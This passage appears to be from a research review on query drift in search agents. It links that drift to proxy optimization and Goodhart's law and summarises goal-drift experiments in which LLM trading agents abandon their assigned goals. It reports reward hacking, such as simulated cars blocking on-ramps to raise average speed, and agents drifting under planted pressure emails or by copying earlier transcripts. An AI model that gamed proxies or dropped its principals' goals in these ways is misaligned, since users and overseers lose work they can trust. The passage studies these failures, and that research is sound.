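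The agent can also delete passages it needs. This was part of the reason it did worse when the researchers combined it with the larger first search. One question asked how much land in Kunming was used to grow flowers in the year a certain exhibition was first held. The agent deleted nine of its ten passages, including the one that gave the year. Neither this mistake nor stopping early is query drift, since the focus of the search stays the same, but the user still gets a wrong or incomplete answer.

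### Where agents get new query words

To find out how often agents take their queries from what they read, researchers need records of many searches. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to an open search service for researchers over six months. They grouped these into 3.97 million sessions. For a large sample of steps from one query to the next, they calculated

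share = (new words that appear in earlier results) / (all new words),

where a new word is one that the previous query did not contain. On average, 54% of new words appeared somewhere in the earlier results, and 49% appeared in the results of the latest search alone. The share was 78% when the agent narrowed its query, 70% when it moved to another aspect of the same topic, 53% when it broadened the query and 21% when it nearly repeated itself.

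These figures could understate or overstate influence. The formula counts a step with no new words as zero, which lowers the average, and almost a third of the steps were near repeats. But a word can appear in the results by coincidence, or it may come from the user's question, which the logs don't contain. As Ning and colleagues point out, finding a word in the results does not show that the agent took it from there.

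*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, which include what the users wrote. About 30% of the words in an agent's first queries traced back to the user's latest message and about 80% to the conversation so far. In later rounds, more of the new words came from search results. A small but growing share appeared in none of these places and probably came from the model's own knowledge, though the researchers could not separate the sources perfectly.

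The agents also shortened the users' messages a great deal. Nearly 80% of the messages had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. Classical expansion starts with a short query and adds to it, so it drifts by giving too much weight to the wrong additions. An agent that condenses a long message can also drift by leaving out the detail that mattered.

Agents tend to write more specific queries as a search goes on. Amani and colleagues found that later queries contained more exact dates, places and names. In Ning and colleagues' sample, agents narrowed the query in 22% of steps and broadened it in only 9%, and nearly half of the broadening steps were immediately followed by narrowing. If an agent has misread the question, narrowing could keep it searching in ever greater detail for the wrong thing, as in the housing-fund example. But good searches also narrow as they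 get closer to an answer, and neither study can show which case was more common.

It is also unclear how much an agent's next query depends on the search results. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, recorded the searches of three small agents, including two versions of *Search-R1*, on about 205,000 questions. They repeated the runs on two of their three question sets with better-ranked search results, and the pattern of rewriting barely changed. They conclude that this pattern probably depends more on the agents' size and training than on retrieval quality. However, they classified only the kind of change from one query to the next, such as adding words or repeating an old query, so better results could still have changed which words the agents added.

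The agents tended to alternate between large changes to the query and exact returns to earlier queries, apparently by trial and error, rather than moving steadily away from where they started. Most searches were short, but one ran to 186 rounds. People usually give up after two or three attempts to reword a query.

### Why similar queries can still drift

If drift means moving away from the user's topic, the similarity between an agent's queries is only a partial measure of it. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this similarity for 26,482 searches by one research agent, using the cosine between learned vectors. Adjacent queries had a mean cosine of 0.657, queries further apart in the same search averaged 0.575, and random pairs from different searches averaged 0.237. If the agent had kept moving in one direction, queries several steps apart would have been almost unrelated,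 so on average it stayed in one area.

But the agent may have been searching the wrong area, because the cosines compare its queries only with each other. If the agent misreads the question in its first query, the later ones can stay close to that query and repeat the error. "Recover housing fund contributions" and "housing fund withdrawal limits" would probably also score as similar because they share most of their subject, even though they call for different answers.

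Small differences between queries can change the results a lot. When the agents in Ning and colleagues' logs narrowed a query, the old and new versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, but only 23% of the documents returned by either query were returned by both.

The largest shifts may also be hard to see in the logs. Ning and colleagues had to infer which requests belonged to the same session, partly from how well each query continued the previous ones, so a query that changed the subject completely could count as the start of a new session. Within a session, the first and last queries differed only moderately, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.79 for fact-seeking questions and 0.72 for questions that needed analysis. It is hard to know how much of that similarity comes from the agents and how much from the grouping method. The first query in a session was also often a rewrite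 already, so the comparison can miss earlier drift.

Low similarity is just as hard to interpret, because a question with several parts often needs queries that look unrelated to it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about a basketball player from Kobe Bryant's 1996 draft class who returned to his original team and then won the Most Valuable Player award two years running. The agent starts with Bryant, finds that he doesn't fit, and drops him from the query. A later search for "Steve Nash Phoenix Suns" would share almost no words with the question, but it would be the right search because Nash is the answer.

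High similarity can even be a fault. In the searches Chen and colleagues studied, all ten results of the first search were new to the agent, but from the eighth search onwards an average of only 3.9 in ten were new. The retriever received only the current query, so it kept returning documents the agent had already read. Chen and colleagues trained a retriever that also receives the main question, the agent's latest reasoning and its earlier queries. On one test, the agent's success rate was 78.7% with this retriever and 72.0% with one that received only the current query. On a harder test, the rates were 49.2% and 45.3%. They designed the new retriever to avoid repetition, so the gain does not measure the amount of drift, but it shows that the current query alone omits information the retriever can use.

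## How far query drift resembles proxy optimization

The nearest published comparison between search and proxy optimization is in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024), which treats the match between a page's content and a query as a proxy for relevance. Website owners then change their pages to raise the match, which makes it a less reliable sign of relevance. Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis of query drift, where a system rewrites its own query, so the comparison here combines two separate literatures.

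### Fixed and moving proxies

Let U(d) be the usefulness of document d for the user's need, and S(d, q) its match to the query q. The system shows the k documents with the highest S. Let V(q) be the average usefulness of that list, and V* the highest average that any k documents in the collection could reach. If the system rewrites the typed query q₀ as q₁, the final list falls short of the best possible list by

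V* − V(q₁) = [V* − V(q₀)] + [V(q₀) − V(q₁)].

The fixed-proxy error, V* − V(q₀), is the usefulness lost by ranking on match to the typed query. This is the standard proxy problem, and it exists even if the system never rewrites the query. The moving-proxy error, V(q₀) − V(q₁), arises because the system replaces q₀ with q₁, a query built from q₀'s top results.

Suppose the list has ten places and the collection has enough relevant documents to fill them. The typed query finds four relevant documents and the rewritten query finds three. Of the seven places the rewritten query fills with irrelevant documents, six are fixed-proxy error and one is moving-proxy error. If the rewritten query had found six relevant documents, the moving-proxy error would have been −2, which is a gain.

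A fixed formula such as Rocchio's update does optimize something in a limited sense. If the match score is the sum of the products of the query's and document's term weights, the average match of the feedback documents is q · c, where c is their centroid. A step in the direction of c raises this average fastest, and Rocchio's update takes that step when γ is 0. The next search picks the documents that best match the new query, which raises the average again or leaves it unchanged. Neither the update nor the search uses U. The mean score rose in the same way in the tire-recycling example.

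Query drift involves only weak optimization. The system calculates a single new query and usually stops after one round, rather than trying many queries and keeping the best one. But even one round can move the query away from what the user wanted, because the new query is based on a ranking that may be wrong.

Whether changing a proxy does harm depends on where the change comes from. Blind feedback calculates the new query from the typed words and the document collection, so it adds no information about this particular user. It can only make better use of the typed words, for instance by finding that documents about rats in space tend to mention the shuttle. A user who marks a document as relevant gives the system new information about the need.

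### Which Goodhart effects fit

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart needs only random error. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so the items with the highest proxy values tend to have lucky errors as well as real merit. In search, a document may rank near the top partly because its author happened to use the same words as the user. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed:

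expected gain in the goal = gain in the proxy × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)).

If usefulness and scoring error have equal variance, a document that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point more useful. This describes the error of a fixed proxy well, and blind feedback then copies into the query some of the words that raised the score by chance. But under these assumptions, average usefulness still rises with the score, only more slowly, so this effect can't explain why further optimization would make the results worse.

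Extremal Goodhart can explain query drift. It occurs when selection pushes the proxy into conditions where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, found what looks like an example in rerankers. As the rerankers scored more documents, the benefit shrank, and past a certain point the results got worse. They often gave high scores to documents that shared neither words nor meaning with the query. Since the query did not change, this is fixed-proxy error. Rewriting the query could cause a similar problem, because an expanded query of a hundred weighted words is unlike anything a person would type.

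Query drift best fits causal Goodhart, where an intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills, which can alter the wind speeds that the builders used to choose the site. In one version, the goal affects the proxy through an intermediate variable, and someone sets that variable directly. In search, that variable is the query. The user's need shapes the query, and the query determines the match score, so a high score is evidence of usefulness only because the query came from the user. When the system writes the query itself, it weakens the connection between the score and usefulness.

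The fit is imperfect. Blind feedback only partly breaks the connection, because the user's words normally stay in the query and also helped choose the feedback documents. Manheim and Garrabrant also assume that the metric is a fixed function of the state of the world, so their model covers drift only if the query counts as part of that state rather than part of the metric.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims, as in search-engine spam. *CHASE* (2026) studies how a population of documents evolves to suit a fixed ranker. Ordinary drift involves no such party, since nobody wrote the documents about Chilean mines to capture searches about Zambia. A spam page could still end up among the feedback documents and add its words to the query, and blind feedback has no defence against that.

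### The overoptimization curve

Overoptimization means pursuing a proxy past the point where further gains on it reduce performance on the true goal. Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of it. They studied reward models, which developers use to train language models. A reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as the proxies.

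The researchers then optimized language models against each proxy by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The gold score R followed

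R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The α term is the initial gain from optimizing, and the β term is a loss that grows with distance. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart.

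Later work extends these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data behind the proxy. If developers train the proxy on M comparisons and allow the model a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

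√(min(log M, K)).

Allowing more divergence therefore helps until K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, the amount of data limits the gain, and more divergence risks overoptimization. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain rose in line with √(log M), which grows by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The result is about preference comparisons and applies only loosely to search, but it suggests that a two-word query can't support much optimization because it carries so little information about the user's intent.

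The true reward doesn't always rise at first, either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

In all these cases the proxy stays fixed during optimization. Gao and colleagues also consider regularly training a new proxy on fresh human judgements. If k rounds cover the same total distance d, their formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. They calculated this from simplifying assumptions rather than measuring it in an experiment, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. It does show that changing the proxy can be safer than keeping it fixed if each change adds new information about the goal, which blind feedback doesn't do.

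### Correlated proxies

The curves show true performance falling from a peak, but people may still end up better off than when they started. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a clearer threshold by comparing against a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. A measure is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

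One of their tests simulates traffic in which a few automated cars travel among human drivers. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. When the researchers trained the automated cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2.28 for ordinary driving to −57.38. Training with the best penalty for departing from ordinary driving raised it to −1.15.

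Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true gain. If r is the correlation and both gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where χ² measures how much the situations and actions under the new policy differ from those under the base policy. Take a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the limit is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

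The threshold applies to search if the typed query is treated as the base policy. Rewriting then does harm when V(q₁) is lower than V(q₀), which means that the moving-proxy error is positive. This test is sensible because the user could have had the results for the typed query. The proof applies less well because it assumes one fixed proxy, while rewriting changes S. A correlation between match and usefulness for the typed query may not hold for the rewritten one, even if the two queries return similar documents.

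### Whether retrieval shows the same rise and fall

The broadest evidence comes from a 2003 workshop where researchers ran eight retrieval systems on the same 150 search topics. Harman and Buckley (2009) report in *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* how mean average precision changed when researchers varied one blind feedback setting at a time.

| What increases | Effect on average precision |
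|---|---|
| Feedback documents, from 1 to 100 | A single peak for each system, mostly at 10 to 20 documents |
| The same, with nonrelevant documents deleted | Slow, steady growth |
| Added words, from 0 to 100 | Growth up to 15 words, then further mild gains for some systems and losses for others |

*A novel model for query expansion using pseudo-relevant web knowledge* (2019) reports a clearer peak in an experiment with added words. Average precision rose until about 15 words had been added, then fell.

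The shape resembles Gao and colleagues' curve, but that is weak evidence of a shared cause, because many things work best at some intermediate amount. In their experiments, the proxy stays the same while the optimization against it gets stronger. Using more feedback documents brings in ones from further down the list, which are less likely to be relevant, but doesn't strengthen the optimization in that sense. When the workshop deleted the nonrelevant documents, the peak disappeared.

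Searching a growing number of documents with a fixed query, as in Jacob and colleagues' reranker tests, is the closer parallel to proxy optimization. Picking the best-scoring document from a collection is much like best-of-n sampling, with n equal to the number of documents. Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n test, with n = 60,000, has a KL divergence of about 10. By the same formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, choosing one document from a million gives 12.8. An ordinary first search therefore already selects strongly on the match score, even though rewriting the query afterwards is a weak step. A decline with a fixed query can also have a more mundane cause. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), the benefit of reranking more documents levelled off or reversed after 30 on one test and 40 on another, possibly because the input had become too long for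 the reranker.

There is less evidence on repeated rounds. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) scored the documents that different rerankers selected in the first and last rounds of searches for long-form answers. The average score for individual documents fell with every reranker, in one case from 24.99 to 19.59. Drift would produce this pattern, but so would a search that finds the easy evidence first and leaves the hard questions until last. The comparison also can't show whether quality rose between those rounds. Retrieval shows a peak for some settings of blind feedback, but nobody has yet shown a rise and fall over rounds that drift alone explains.

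### Objections to the comparison

A ranker can belong in the same category as a system that games its reward even though it has no incentive to mislead anyone, because only adversarial Goodhart requires an opponent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summing up research on reward hacking, describes the gap between measured and true quality as a property of the proxy, not of the optimizer's intent. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but overoptimization occurred anyway. A remedy that works for blind feedback may still not work for agents, because a fixed formula can't learn to get around a safeguard, while training might teach an agent to do so.

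The objection that drift is plain estimation error is harder to answer. On this view, the system misestimates the vocabulary of relevant documents because its sample is bad. The workshop's results support this, since deleting the nonrelevant documents removed the decline. For a single round of feedback, estimation error is the simpler explanation, and proxy optimization adds little to it.

Errors in feedback documents differ from those in a random sample, which point in different directions and tend to cancel out as the sample grows. The same match score selects the feedback documents and ranks the next list, so if a document ranks high because of a quirk in the scoring, feeding it back will tend to strengthen its effect. When the workshop's systems exchanged feedback documents, they very often did better with another system's documents than with their own. Harman and Buckley add that the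 number of relevant documents alone did not explain the effects of swapping. This would be expected if systems reinforce their own mistakes, although the borrowed documents may have been better in some other way.

Nonrelevant samples also can't be the only cause of drift, because certain relevant documents made the results worse for every system at the workshop.

Another valid objection is that expansion helps on average, so the rewritten query is often the better proxy. Blind feedback raised average precision by 10% to 20% for the workshop's systems, which means the moving-proxy error was negative on average. Blind feedback as a whole is therefore not a proxy failure. The comparison applies to the searches that get worse, which the system can't identify. Choosing the best number of added words for each topic with hindsight could improve results by as much as 30%, so a single setting for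 all topics misses a substantial improvement.

The comparison with proxy optimization allows for both gains and losses, so it doesn't predict much. Its prediction about repeated feedback is easier to test. Feedback that adds no new information about the user's need should stop helping after a few rounds and then do harm, while feedback with real relevance judgements should keep helping for longer. Harman's experimental results fit the second half of this prediction, and so do those of *ReFIT* if a reranker's scores count as better evidence about the need. A full test would run both kinds of feedback on the same queries and report the results of every round.

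The last objection is to the idea that pursuing a proxy is harmful at all. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when that idea holds rather than rejecting it. Neth's model, which builds on earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, describes the world by several features, each of which takes resources to improve. The proxy measures only some of them. Maximizing it eventually drives every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible value, because lowering those features frees resources for the measured ones.

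Whether optimizing a proxy does harm depends on the starting point. In one example, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and limited resources force a trade-off between x and y. Maximizing x gives a true value of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who starts at x = 3 and y = 3 (true value 6) but a gain for someone who starts at x = 2 and y = 2 (true value 4). Neth's condition for harm, called Actual Balance, is that some unmeasured feature starts above its minimum, and that any outcome with this feature at its minimum would be worse than the starting point.

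Search has similar trade-offs. If the system scales the query to a fixed length, more weight on "plastic" leaves less for "tires", and adding a document to a list of ten results pushes another out. But Neth's results describe the long run, and blind feedback usually stops after one round, so those results give little reason to expect harm from a single rewrite.

Results on proxy optimization are more useful for understanding how to change a proxy safely. Neth considers replacing the proxy whenever it starts to fail, and finds that the known method for doing this requires measuring how much each feature contributes to the true value. A weaker strategy is to stop when things get worse and then look for a better proxy, which requires knowing only whether the true value is rising or falling. A live search with blind feedback has no access to even that information, and it changes its proxy on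 schedule whether or not the old one was failing.

The example also suggests that rewriting should do the most harm where the original query was already good. The agent in *Fishing for Answers* fits this pattern because rewriting hurt its results on the easiest questions and improved them on the hardest. Blind feedback tends to show the opposite pattern because it relies on the documents from the first search, which may be poor, while a language model can draw on the question and its own knowledge. Neth's model has no counterpart to these patterns because the quality of its proxy doesn't depend on the starting point.

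## Agents that replace an assigned goal with a subgoal

An agent on a long task spends most of its time on subgoals. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the agent splits its goal into manageable subgoals that guide its next actions, then checks whether it has met the goal before it stops. An agent working on a research project might begin with a literature review. The review helps until the agent knows enough to start the research. If the agent keeps collecting papers after that, the subgoal no longer serves the project, even though each new paper may look worth reading.

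Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. They are particularly concerned about intrinsification, a term they take from earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues. It means that an AI system adopts an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective. (An instrumental goal is one that matters only as a means to something else, as a subgoal does.)

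An agent can also confuse means with ends when it infers what a person wants. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste or think vegetables are healthier. Both reasons lead to the same choice, but learning that the vegetables were bad for her would change it only if she had chosen them for her health. The paper uses a simple model to show that, in some environments, an agent that treats means as ends produces very bad outcomes.

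An agent is often right to change a subgoal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) counts changing priorities in response to new intelligence as acceptable adaptation, and pursuing a mistaken reading of someone's intent as drift. By this definition, the agent that turned the housing-fund question into a search about withdrawal limits had drifted by its first query. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure the difference between adaptation and drift, but none is standard yet.

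Agents can handle a subgoal well when the task is short. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in a grid world where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach its goal, and it succeeded every time. However, goal-like objects that had no use in the task distracted the same agent, possibly because it had learned in training to associate things like keys with progress in games. Unlike query drift, this distraction did not result from the agent's earlier actions in the task. Testing whether earlier actions can pull an agent off course requires a longer task.

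### The trading experiment

Arike and colleagues had language models manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) set one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each simulated quarter, the agent read an update and bought or sold stocks. One group of stocks suited the profit goal and the other the emissions goal, so the researchers could measure drift from the agent's trades without relying on what it said about its aims.

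They used four settings.

| Setting | Pressure towards the other goal | Temporary subgoal | Steps scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None | Used for comparison |
| Adversarial pressure | Throughout | None | 30 |
| Goal switching | None | First 2 to 64 steps | 10 |
| Both | After the subgoal ends | First 2 to 64 steps | 10 |

The pressure came from news about more successful competitors, emails from unhappy stakeholders and employees, and distracting technical questions. Once an agent had drifted, it also received favorable news stories about its new strategy. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change the agent's goal.

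In goal switching, the agent had a system prompt that required it to pursue the other goal first, as a step towards the main one. For example, it might have to maximize profits until the firm managed more than $5 billion, and then return to cutting emissions. The agent had to check the total itself and notice when it passed the threshold.

The score for drift through action is

φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if the result is negative,

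where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks suited to its assigned goal, b is the baseline run and e is the run under test. If the agent invested 80% of its budget in those stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Keeping cash instead of investing it also raises the score.

Drift through inaction applies only after a subgoal. Its score is

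ψ_e − ψ_b, or 0 if the result is negative,

where ψ is the share of the final portfolio still held in stocks suited to the subgoal. An agent that ended with half its portfolio in those stocks, compared with a tenth in the baseline run, would score 0.4. The system prompt explicitly told the agent to sell them.

The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds and averaged the scores. Because a negative difference counts as 0, chance variation between runs can raise the average but can't lower it below 0. Very small scores are therefore weak evidence of drift.

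### What made the agents drift

The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Under pressure, with a weak prompt that only stated the profit goal, their scores for drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With emissions as the assigned goal, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9.

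A stronger prompt told the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should spend its whole budget on it and ignore the other goal. This reduced drift significantly for every model and nearly eliminated it overall. Some of the drift under the weak prompt may therefore have come from agents guessing at what an unclear assignment meant. The emails came from the firm's own stakeholders and staff, so an agent could reasonably take them as evidence of what the firm wanted. Messages that presented the change as a way to help people, such as pension holders, also caused more drift than blunt demands.

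The strong prompt did not prevent drift after agents had pursued a subgoal. In these tests, the main goal was to cut emissions and the temporary subgoal was to make profits. Every model's drift score rose as the profit phase got longer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted noticeably only after the longest phase, with pressure added. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits, without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and roughly 90,000 tokens. The paper reports an inaction score of 0.72 for it in the hardest test, but elsewhere describes its drift there as minimal.

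Agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. Without outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku returned to its assigned goal in new purchases once the profit phase ended, buying almost entirely the right stocks. But the longer it had pursued the profit subgoal, the more of the old stocks it kept.

At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the assigned goal. When the other models answered incorrectly after goal switching alone, they almost always described a mixture of the two goals, such as balancing profits and emissions. With pressure added, GPT-4o mini gave a wrong or mixed goal in a large majority of runs. For these older models, the goal an agent stated generally matched how it traded.

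### The evidence for pattern-matching

A language model continues the text in its context (all the text it reads before it acts), and many examples of a behaviour there can make that behaviour more likely. After a long profit phase, the agent's context contains dozens of its own profit-seeking trades. Arike and colleagues suspected that the agent was copying these trades, and tested this against other explanations.

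They first replaced the profit phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. If agents drifted only because the system prompt was far back in the context, the replacement should have caused as much drift as before. Drift was much lower, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell.

In another test, the agent had an empty history but the same portfolio. It still had all the unwanted stocks to sell, yet drift no longer rose with the length of the profit phase, so the portfolio's complexity can't explain the original trend. Since neither length nor complexity accounts for much of the drift, the most likely remaining cause is the history's content.

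To test copying directly, the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced everything the agent had written in the profit phase with random strings. The more of these strings an agent had in its history, the higher its drift score. The models that had drifted most in the original task also tended to be the most affected, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. They still conclude that pattern-matching is the primary cause, a stronger claim than this test alone supports.

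In another test, models continued each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks after taking over from GPT-4o mini, which it had never done after its own profit phase. A large gap between the models remained in both cases, so the history was not the only influence on drift.

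*Technical Report* (2025), the study's first version, advised against using this task to compare future models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also thought real agents were unlikely to face such a simple choice between two goals, or such explicit and persistent pressure.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured drift at each step as

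0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

An agent with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. This score returns to 0 if the agent corrects its portfolio, while Arike and colleagues' score for drift through action accumulates over a run.

All the newer models showed no drift, or almost none, over 30 steps when they were given the goal of maximizing profits and put under the original pressure. GPT-4o mini, which Menon and colleagues included for comparison, still drifted.

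The researchers then gave the newer models a 30-step transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them manage the portfolio for the next ten steps. Several models that had resisted the pressure now drifted too. The table compares this result with two further tests. "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they act.

| Model | After GPT-4o mini's transcript | Switches when its assigned goal is reversed | Follows the system prompt over the user |
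|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovers | Yes | Always |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts drift | No | Often |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts drift | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Recovers partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adopts some drift | No | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Recovers partly | Yes | More often than the standard version |

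Every model in the first test continued the same transcript, so the result may depend on details of that transcript. Most models' scores also varied a lot between runs.

The goal-reversal test used each model's own history. After a model had pursued profits for 15 steps, the researchers edited the system prompt to assign emissions reduction instead, without adding a message to announce the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The models that didn't switch may have missed the edit, or they may have given more weight to their earlier actions than to the new instruction.

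Menon and colleagues also tested goal switching, this time with emissions as the temporary goal and profits as the main one. The newer models consistently recognized when to change goals, and most drifted little afterwards, although Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted more. When the models instead took over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after the end of a 32-step emissions phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within the next ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had.

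Unclear instructions explain some of these failures. GPT-5-mini succeeded consistently when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the firm already held, but struggled to follow the goal perfectly when this was not explicit. The wording made less difference to the other models.

The last column of the table shows results from an instruction-hierarchy test, which measures whether a model puts its system prompt above a conflicting message from the user. The test is short and easy to run, but it did not reliably predict resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B did well on it and readily inherited drift, while the Gemini models did badly and still adopted a reversed goal without difficulty. Obeying the system prompt when a user openly contradicts it seems to be a different skill from returning to it after a long history of doing something else.

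Inherited drift was also weaker in a second environment, where agents ordered an emergency room queue and were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. They faced pressure to treat the sickest first, including patients dying while they waited. The drift score was the share of possible ordering mistakes that the agent made. For example, two insured and two uninsured patients allow four possible mistakes, so placing one uninsured patient ahead of one insured patient scores 0.25. Most newer models scored low under pressure, and when given GPT-4o mini's transcript, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

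Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio. The models' own values may also have affected the scores. A model that puts a dying patient first is scored as having drifted, but it may be rejecting a goal that many people would think wrong.

### How far the mechanism matches query drift

Blind feedback uses its first results as evidence about what to do next, and the trading agent uses its past trades the same way. Neither process checks whether the earlier output served the original purpose. Inherited drift also resembles a problem in repeated search that Kurland and colleagues warned about, in which bad documents could contaminate the process early on.

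The parallel with proxy optimization is much weaker for these agents than for blind feedback. In blind feedback, the match score improves even as the search drifts, but no comparable score improves when an agent imitates random strings. The trading experiments support the idea that an agent's earlier output can reinforce itself, but they don't show an agent scoring better on its subgoal at the expense of its goal.

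The competing goal also comes from a different source. In ordinary query drift, nobody tries to divert the agent from its goal, whereas these researchers wrote news stories and emails to do that. The goal-switching tests without such messages are closer to query drift, but the subgoal still came from the system prompt. The experiments therefore test whether an agent can drop a subgoal it was given, not whether it would form a bad one from its own findings, as the housing-fund agent did.

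Agents also have a clearer record of what they are supposed to do. The trading agent's full instructions remain in its context, while a rewritten query contains at most a few of the user's words. Even so, several newer models identified the right goal but failed to act on it. Such an agent could state its goal correctly when asked and still hold the wrong portfolio.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score would combine. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the agent's later context. In binding drift, the goal and the thing it refers to are both present, but the model loses the connection between them. The housing-fund search looks more like binding drift, because the model still had the user's question when it searched for the wrong rules. Commitment drift is a risk when software compresses a long history. *The Horizon Gap*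 (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that this compression can silently erase information the agent still needs.

### Tests on models from late 2026

The most relevant recent test found almost no drift. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build browser games from written specifications, starting with an empty folder. A typical build took hours and around a thousand model calls, and the software compressed the agent's context several times. To check for drift, the researchers divided each run into quarters and had a language model judge whether a sample of the agent's operations still served the assigned task. It judged that 100% of the sampled operations did for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3.

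Kimi K3's lowest figure on the largest games was 84.5%, in the first quarter of the run. If drift built up over time, the lowest figure would come later. Many of its violations concerned how it carried out the task, such as writing code when the instructions asked only for a plan. Excluding those violations raised its overall figure to 99.3%.

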